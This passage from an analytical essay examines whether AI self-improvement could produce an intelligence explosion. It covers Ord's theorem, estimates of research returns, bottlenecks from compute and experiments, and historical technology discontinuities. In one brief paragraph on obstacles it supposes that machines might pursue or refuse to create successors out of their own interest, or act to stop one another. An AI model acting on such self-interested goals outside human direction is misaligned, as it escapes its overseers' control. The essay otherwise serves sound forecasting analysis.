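Another assumption in the equations is that every improvement immediately helps with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, drops this assumption and divides the process into rounds. In each round, the current AI produces a better one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

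His singularity theorem states that capability has a pole, meaning it reaches infinity at a finite date, if and only if two conditions hold. The infinitely many rounds must take a finite total time, and capability must eventually pass every level. The first condition is necessary because each round adds only a finite amount. If the total time were infinite, only finitely many rounds would be complete by any given date, so capability would still be finite, however large the gains.

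Suppose each round of research takes a year and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, in year 5, 3,263,442. It keeps accelerating but is finite in every year. If capability instead grew continuously, at a rate proportional to its square, it would follow a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite time.

For a runaway, the rounds must shorten quickly enough that their total time is finite. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit, although it grows very slowly (20 years is enough for more than 250 million rounds). If each round lasts half as long as the one before, starting with a first round of one year, the total is two years. When the rounds shorten fast enough, a gain of 1 unit per round is sufficient for a runaway. The gains can even shrink, provided that their sum has no limit.

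Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example with squares, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but every round still takes a year, so there is no pole. Ord also gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. If the rate kept rising by ten points a month, growth would keep accelerating without becoming infinite.

In the model by Li and colleagues, a fixed delay removes the pole, but growth still accelerates if r is above 1. In the long run, the total number of doublings since the start is multiplied by r in each delay period. If r is 1.2 and the delay is six months, a process that has completed 100 doublings will have completed about 120 six months later.

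Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He thinks an explosion, if it happens, might start from exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. In the terms used earlier, this is a bend spread over the period in which the rounds shorten. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change. If it simply made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

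The theorem also limits the problem of scale in Chalmers's argument. If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm, so switching between these two scales cannot remove a pole. Acceleration depends more on the choice of scale, because a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not. Other changes of scale can remove a pole. If a program makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100 percent.

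Ord's result separates two claims that the simple growth law combines. An r above 1 can make growth accelerate, but a pole also requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero. Hardly anyone expects a real pole, so defenders of an intelligence explosion lose little by giving it up, but they still need to show that r is above 1.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and readily take the bait. Later catches take hours, then days, because the fish that remain are warier and live deeper. He adds that the difficulty comes from the pond, so AIs doing research would face it just as people do.

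He gives several examples. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. His main example is semiconductor research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that the field's research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's law going only by devoting far more labour and capital to research.

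This rules out Bostrom's assumption of constant effort, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period. Effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. In the pond analogy, the fish got harder to catch, but each doubling of fishing effort still doubled the total catch several times.

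Thorstad concludes that hardware improvement has become more recalcitrant, which is true if recalcitrance means the effort needed for another doubling. But in Bostrom's formula it means the effort needed for another unit, and if the unit is a transistor, that effort fell enormously. Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the number of transistors. If he is right, an r of 5 for transistors could correspond to a much lower r for intelligence. That 5 also describes chips, which people make in factories, and doesn't carry over to software.

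Defenders can also reply that growth models have included diminishing returns for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu start from a model in which ideas get harder to find, then let AI do the work of people. Human labour is the one input that an economy can't easily expand through investment. Once AI can replace it, the economy can invest its output in more machines and AI workers, which produce more output and ideas. Growth in the model is then hyperbolic if the sum of r, for research across the whole economy, and the exponent on capital is more than 1. That exponent is 1 if doubling all machines, including AI workers, doubles output at a given level of technology.

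Using the estimates by Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu find that the condition holds as long as the exponent on capital is at least 0.68. This implies an r of about 0.32 for the economy as a whole, far below the threshold for a runaway driven by ideas alone. In this model, growth accelerates because the economy also builds more machines. So they successfully answer the claim that diminishing returns rule out explosive growth, but they don't show that better software could produce an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of hardware.

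They also calculate growth without new ideas. If an AI system that does an average American worker's job costs about $15,000, and the economy invests a fifth of its output, adding AI workers can by itself push growth above 30 percent a year. The largest economies now grow by a few percent a year, so this would be a large acceleration, but growth would then stay exponential.

Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance that widespread automation, followed by economic growth above 30 percent a year, will happen this century. They warn that this prediction applies growth models to conditions in which no one has seen them work. Thorstad thinks such economic forecasts deserve serious consideration, and treats them as weaker claims than the singularity hypothesis, which is about the intelligence of machines.

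### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r for AI software by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his own estimate with earlier ones. The research organisation Forethought published two in 2025, the first by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the second by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. That year Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, also published estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models and computer vision (programs that recognise images). Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied computer chess in 2024.

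| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times of AI software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

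Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Another estimate comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Li and colleagues report its central values as 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39. If efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, these values put the pole less than 17 months away. Li and colleagues offer this calculation as an illustration and warn against reading it as a forecast.

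Tadepalli's own estimate shows why the ranges are so wide. He estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at laboratories such as OpenAI about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. The efficiency figure pools four sources. In the one he trusts most, which is based on the prices of openly available models, the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year. Another source, which includes only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, shows a gain of just 2.6-fold over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Used alone, the source he trusts most would give an r of about 1.4, and the other about 0.1.

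All these estimates also use data from years when laboratories were rapidly adding computing power. If the extra hardware produced some of the gains, for example by allowing more experiments, r for a fixed stock of hardware is lower than these estimates.

An r just above 1 would technically mean a runaway, but the time to the first thousandfold gain in efficiency depends much more on the size of the AI workforce than on whether r is slightly above or below 1. If β is 1 and efficiency initially grows 2.5-fold a year, that gain takes about 6 years with r at 1.07, 7.5 years at 1 and 9.7 years at 0.93. With r at 1.89, the central estimate for language models, it takes less than 15 months. An AI workforce that starts out large enough to make research ten times as fast would cut each of these times to a tenth.

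### An explosion in 49 percent of simulations

The growth law treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks this is implausible. He points out that under this law, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord similarly criticises such models for describing an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaving out the growth of intelligence itself.

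Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Each has its own version of r, and a runaway requires both to be above 1.

In the long run, the slower of two kinds of progress, in AI's efficiency and in its capability, limits the pace of machine-driven research. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI does a huge amount of work on some tasks, but people still have to do the others. AI can take on more and more tasks when only capability improves fast enough, but the same hardware has to cover them all, so each gets less computing.

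Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

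This gives an r of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, and 1.07 for efficiency, only just above it. To account for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible values.

| Which version of r was above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so that progress runs away | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

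The 49 percent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, as he emphasises. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress ran away, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

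The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could make a runaway less likely. It also has no delay between rounds, so its runaways all end in a pole, which Ord's theorem rules out if rounds can't become arbitrarily short. On the other hand, AI never takes over all the research in this model, and an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient. These last two simplifications could matter a great deal if AI surpasses the best human researchers.

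### Are the loops strong enough now?

Cunningham and eight other economists conclude that the feedback loops from AI improving research are "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power.

Their calculation uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Better software changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it also makes AI models more capable, which helps researchers find that improvement. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the second effect by multiplying the elasticities of its two steps, from software to capability and from capability to new improvements. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if the two effects add up to more than 1. In the growth law with AI doing all the research, the first effect has a strength of 1 − β and the second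 has a strength of λ, so the condition reduces to r above 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining the results of many tests into one score. A self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point gain to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) came into use. Over ten points, a gain of 15 percent per point would make research about four times as productive, while 9 percent would make it about 2.4 times as productive.

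The 9 percent estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the paper's calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also consider whether AI might get better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. Chalmers allowed for this when he distinguished the capacity that drives the explosion from the capacities people care about.

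The finding that the loops are too weak today is compatible with Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli asks whether recent rates of progress would eventually lead to a runaway if hardware and staff stayed fixed, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to sustain the loops. If people and AI could replace each other and r were 1.07, AI would have to supply more than 93 percent of the research effort before the loop could sustain itself. The loop could therefore be too weak for most of the transition, even if it later ran away.

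## What could stop the growth from lasting?

A runaway loop can still stop after a few rounds, leaving machines only a little better than when it began. The more ambitious forms of the argument, such as Chalmers's case for AI++, require much larger gains. Thorstad quotes two other defenders, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. A hundredfold gain takes almost seven doublings and a thousandfold gain takes about ten, and growth has to stay fast throughout.

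World population is an example of how accelerating growth can fall short of this. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, when von Foerster's hyperbola still seemed to fit, but that is only 1.3 doublings. If it peaks at 10.3 billion, as the United Nations expects, it will have doubled 2.7 times since 1900. Thorstad infers that defenders have to show why fast growth would continue while intelligence increases many times over. He is right about AI++, but a smaller gain could still change the course of history, so a Singularity may still be possible even if an obstacle rules out AI++.

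The returns parameter r already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find, but other obstacles could stop the growth even if r is above 1.

### When one-tenth of the work stays slow

Thorstad takes his main argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the remaining tenth does not, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. The table shows a job that takes 100 hours, of which engineers speed up either 90 or 99.

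| Speed of the improved part | Speed of the whole job, 90 hours improved | Speed of the whole job, 99 hours improved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

If 90 hours of a 100-hour task can be sped up, doing them a thousand times as fast instead of a hundred shortens the whole task only from 10.9 hours to about 10.1. Speeding up nine of the ten remaining hours as well raises the maximum overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

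How much a process can speed up depends on how much of it can't be improved. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm that combines search, computation and storage. If a tenth of its running time can't be reduced, it can never run more than ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI can improve only one of two necessary algorithms. Efficiency rises quickly while that algorithm uses most of the computing power, then stalls once the other one does, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Some parts of a system can be improved, but only by a limited amount. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

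If the slow tenth is part of the research process, it limits the pace of progress but not how far progress can go. Software efficiency that grows 2.5-fold a year would grow about 9,500-fold in a year that brought ten years' worth of progress. Harder problems would reduce that figure, but the trend would still bend sharply upwards. Thorstad writes in one place that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and in another that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. A bottleneck in research could stop the acceleration but leave progress much faster than before.

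### Getting around the slow step

If one part of an algorithm is slow, engineers can replace the whole algorithm. Thorstad answers that computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time, so these may already be close to their best possible performance. He doesn't show that they are, and recent gains in efficiency suggest that AI software can still improve.

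In research, the slow steps may be those that only people can do. When some tasks become very cheap, the tasks that resist improvement take up a growing share of the total cost and eventually limit the overall speed. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes Aghion and colleagues, who conclude that the effect "can prevent explosive growth" when AI automates the production of ideas. The post, which is about economic growth, predicts that AI will bring a series of S-curves that add up to a dramatic but temporary speed-up.

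Aghion and colleagues say "can" because the outcome depends on whether the slow tasks stay slow. If each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, as Tadepalli estimates, the share of work left to humans would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent in about two and a half doublings. That would take 11 months at the recent pace, or two years if the gains come only from better software. The limit set by automating nine-tenths of the work would therefore rise tenfold while laboratories were still approaching it.

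This is a good reply if the remaining tasks are like those AI has already taken over, but they may be harder, since laboratories would presumably automate the easiest tasks first. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of research "taste", which means judging which ideas are worth trying. Chan and colleagues think that fast enough automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow research.

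Training data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from its own attempts because a computer can check the answers. AI research also gives quick feedback, but an experiment in biology may take weeks and produce an unclear result. AI might therefore keep improving itself despite a shortage of data, but in a narrower range of fields, with machines far ahead of people in programming and much less so in medicine.

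### Can more researchers replace more computing power?

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training trial models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. If better software multiplies the number of AI researchers but the number of chips stays the same, those researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

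How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Bricks and bricklayers have an elasticity close to zero, because extra bricklayers can't build a wall without bricks. The table shows a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power. At the start, computing and researchers count equally, and research effort is 1.

| Number of researchers | Effort, elasticity 0.5 | Effort, elasticity 1 | Effort, elasticity 2 |
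|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times as many | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, which is 2 in this example. At 1 or above, it has none.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, a growing number of AI researchers could largely make up for a fixed number of chips.

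Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they redid the calculation, counting experiments close in size to the largest models of the day instead of raw computing power. Computing got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if these experiments were essential. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

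One reason to prefer the second version is that accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. But the second version's data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The ratio also fits badly with the estimate that experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs.

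Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's 2026 simulations use a central elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. But he took the 0.61 from an earlier model of AI automation, and it measures how far work on one research task can make up for a lack of work on another, which is a different quantity.

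The nine-tenths limit depends heavily on how well some tasks can substitute for others. The limit of 10 assumes that every task is needed in a fixed proportion, an elasticity of zero. At Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, his formula allows research effort to rise about 370-fold when AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, and about 130,000-fold when it can do 99 percent. These limits are finite, but high enough to allow a very large acceleration.

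Defenders can reply that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a trial a thousandth of the size of the largest AI model is good enough, researchers can run a thousand times as many trials on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model and find that it makes research more productive without changing the elasticity. If the elasticity is below 1, small experiments raise the ceiling but don't remove it. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

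Chan and colleagues think such improvements are plausible and note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and co-authors that efficiency in the main stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Some of the most valuable improvements may therefore hardly show up in small experiments.

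### Months for training and years for chips

Some steps take time even when nothing is in short supply. Chan et al. report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord and Li et al. showed that a fixed delay like this rules out a pole, where capability would become infinite in finite time. Growth could still be very fast, though. Four generations a year, each ten times as capable as the last, would multiply capability by ten thousand.

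Training times can also change. Suppose the first training run takes three months, each new model needs four times as much training as the one before, and developers use the same chips throughout. If training becomes eight times as efficient with each generation, the second run takes six weeks and the third takes three weeks. If it becomes four times as efficient, every run takes three months. If it becomes twice as efficient, the second run takes six months and the third takes a year. So more efficient training shortens the rounds only if developers don't use up all the savings on bigger models. Developers can also avoid starting again by improving a model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

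Making new chips takes much longer. Thorstad doubts that mining key materials, building factories and equipment, and supplying electricity could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Few defenders of the argument would disagree, which is one reason many of them now focus on software. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. These developers now employ thousands of researchers, so the first thousandfold increase in the research workforce would not require a new factory. However, all those researchers would still have to share the existing chips for their experiments.

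The shortage of chips matters most in the fastest scenarios. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, an explosion that took three months would have to run on roughly the chips that already exist, but one that took three years would have about 36 times as many by the end. Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This economic feedback loop, as Cunningham and colleagues call it, might weaken if power or capital ran short. They also point out that software has so far improved alongside rapid growth in computing power. Nobody knows how well software would improve if that growth stopped.

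### Energy and the laws of physics

Thorstad uses Moore's law to show how physical limits stop a trend. Packing more transistors into the same area raises the energy flowing through a circuit, which can make it overheat. New factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across, and shrinking them to one atom would fit only about a hundred times as many on a flat chip, which is less than seven doublings. Chalmers's fallback, in which machines match human intelligence but think about 160 million times faster, needs 27 doublings.

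Limits on transistors don't apply to every kind of computer, and they apply even less to software. Chalmers thinks that human brains are nowhere near the physical limits. This is easy to believe for speed, because nerve signals travel at little more than 100 metres per second, while signals in electronic circuits travel about a million times as fast. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, constraints that a data centre doesn't have. It is harder to say how much better thinking could get, because nobody knows what the best possible mind of a given size and speed could do.

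Machines could run out of energy long before they reached these limits. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines more intelligent than people, and thinks those machines would find new sources. New sources would help only if the machines could build power plants quickly enough. Chalmers also counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, so his conclusion that there will be AI++ absent defeaters would still be true if every attempt at AI++ failed for lack of electricity. This protects the argument from the objection but makes the conclusion less useful as a forecast.

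### Does more computing power bring more intelligence?

Growth in computing power or software efficiency matters only if it makes machines better at something. Thorstad argues that it does so much less than defenders of the singularity argument suppose. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that covers chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and models of underground oil reservoirs. Thorstad reports that in each field, each doubling of computing power brought at best roughly the same gain as the one before.

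If intelligence rises by only a fixed amount each time hardware doubles, an intelligence explosion would need an enormous amount of computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits doubled about 25 times between 1972 and 2022, which is roughly a 33-million-fold increase. Thorstad rejects the view that this made computers 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling adds one point of intelligence, they gained 25 points. Gaining another 25 would take another 33 million times as much hardware, and the 50 points after that would take a further million billion times as much.

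For chess and Go, the linear result depends on the logarithmic rating scale, as explained earlier. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad's argument better. Small errors in the starting measurements double every few days, so each extra day of useful forecast requires the starting errors to shrink by a constant factor. People plan in days, so this result doesn't merely reflect the choice of scale. The difficulty comes from the atmosphere, so a more intelligent forecaster would face it too.

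The most relevant scale for an intelligence explosion is how much AI research a system can do. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that a tenfold increase in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, whatever the starting point, which is the same linear pattern that Thompson and colleagues found. But if each point makes AI research 9 percent more productive, as they roughly estimate, 15 points make it 3.6 times as productive. A linear rise in the index then means an exponential rise in research productivity, though still too slow for the loop to sustain itself.

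Thorstad also wrote that defenders had produced no plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon now grows exponentially, although people can disagree about whether it measures intelligence. Defenders also have an answer that doesn't depend on such a measure. More efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips, so research could speed up even if the intelligence of each machine rose slowly. At first, there would be a population explosion of capable researchers but no AI++.

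### Which obstacles could prevent a break

Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle, and it could prevent a break even if the rest of the argument is right. People might decide not to build more intelligent machines, or the machines might see that creating successors was not in their own interest. A defender of the argument can answer that one machine with a strong desire to create successors would be enough to keep the growth going. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that machine comes first, but that otherwise other machines might be able to stop it.

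Among the technical obstacles, the need for experiments could do the most to prevent a break driven by software alone. If extra researchers are useless without extra chips to run experiments on, automating research would hardly speed it up, and progress would depend on the supply of hardware, as it does now. Tasks that only people can do would also limit the speedup if they made up a large part of research. If people still had to do half the work, and neither half could replace the other, research could at most double in speed.

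The remaining technical obstacles mostly limit the size of a break. Training times rule out a pole but allow a steep bend. The need to build chip factories matters less if the change takes years. Physical limits would prevent a break only if they were close to the human level, which is unlikely. Sublinear performance is a strong objection to AI++, but a much weaker one to a large workforce of machines about as capable as good human researchers and many times as fast.

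## How often has technology jumped off its trend?

Thorstad demands extraordinary evidence for an intelligence explosion, which puts the burden of proof on people who predict one. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence for it, and he adds that showing an intelligence explosion is physically possible isn't enough.

The less probable a claim is at the start, the stronger the evidence for it must be. Suppose a piece of evidence is twenty times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. That evidence would raise the claim's probability from one in a thousand to about 2 percent, or from one in ten to about 69 percent. So two people who start with different probabilities can agree about the strength of every argument for an explosion and still reach opposite conclusions.

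The starting probability is lower for more ambitious claims. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The history of technology can also help set the starting probability. If technologies hardly ever leave their trends, a sudden break in AI progress deserves more suspicion than if they often do.

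### Measuring jumps in years

From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts searched history for technologies that had suddenly jumped ahead of their trends. It calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains the method with an invented example. A quantity that had been rising by 2 a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.

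This is a step in the sense used earlier. AI Impacts counts steps that land more than ten years ahead of the trend and labels those of at least a hundred years "large". A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the step to stand out, and if so called it robust. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in record heights, but it is not on the list of large robust steps. Builders had hardly raised the record since the pyramids, so there was presumably too little of a trend to extend.

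*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises results for 37 trends, though the project's tables list 38. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century of progress, and 53 produced smaller or less robust ones.

| Event | Quantity that jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
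| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
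| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The size of a jump depends on what is measured. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable was an enormous advance for short messages but perhaps no advance for long ones.

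The answer also depends on the curve that researchers extend. They normally assumed linear or exponential progress, which puts the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships, which Grace uses as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing more like a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing that way, and on many measures forty years passed before anyone built one bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

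### A real jump and a suspected one

Engineers compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, this figure rose from about 0.5 to about 2, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, another eleven doublings that would have taken about 5,500 years at the old rate. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

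After the jump that nuclear weapons brought, explosives also improved much faster than before. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times the strength of TNT, up from 4,500 times in 1945. That is about ten doublings in fifteen years, or one every eighteen months.

The first nuclear weapons do not appear to have suddenly made explosions cheaper. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,400 per ton in 1920, while producing one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. Including factories and other fixed costs raises the bomb's figure to about $111,000 per ton. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

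American companies began mass-producing penicillin between 1942 and 1944, and deaths from syphilis fell steeply in that decade, but AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the death rate. The largest departure from trend was five years, in about 1940, two years before the United States had made enough penicillin to treat ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis, launched in 1938, may explain part of the early fall.

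Doctors reported that the older treatment with arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it. But it took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days. If about 85 percent of penicillin patients recovered and nearly all finished the course, penicillin would have cured about 85 of every 100 patients, compared with 23 for the older drugs. Penicillin was far better, but its benefits spread over several years, and AI Impacts describes the progress as "quick but not abrupt".

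### What the large jumps had in common

Several large jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Crossing the Atlantic at that speed would have put it only six years ahead of the liners, but it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Engineers improved speed and range for sixteen years before the British airmen Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919, about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record speed for crossing the ocean therefore jumped suddenly, even though aeroplanes had improved gradually.

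The missile of 1957 is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Grace estimates that a missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the aircraft that held the previous record flew at 288 knots. She points out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. AI research could jump in a similar way if steady progress let machines take over the last tasks that still need people.

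Other jumps depended more on what someone was willing to pay for. Over seven thousand years, the height of the tallest structures rose only from 5 to 13 metres. The Egyptians then reached 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The steamship *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was inaccurate and carried a small payload, since its main purpose was to frighten people. These cases suggest that large jumps are easier where people have not already pushed a quantity as far as they can.

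AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for product features that are useful but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The other trends averaged 0.7 jumps. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job contained a large jump.

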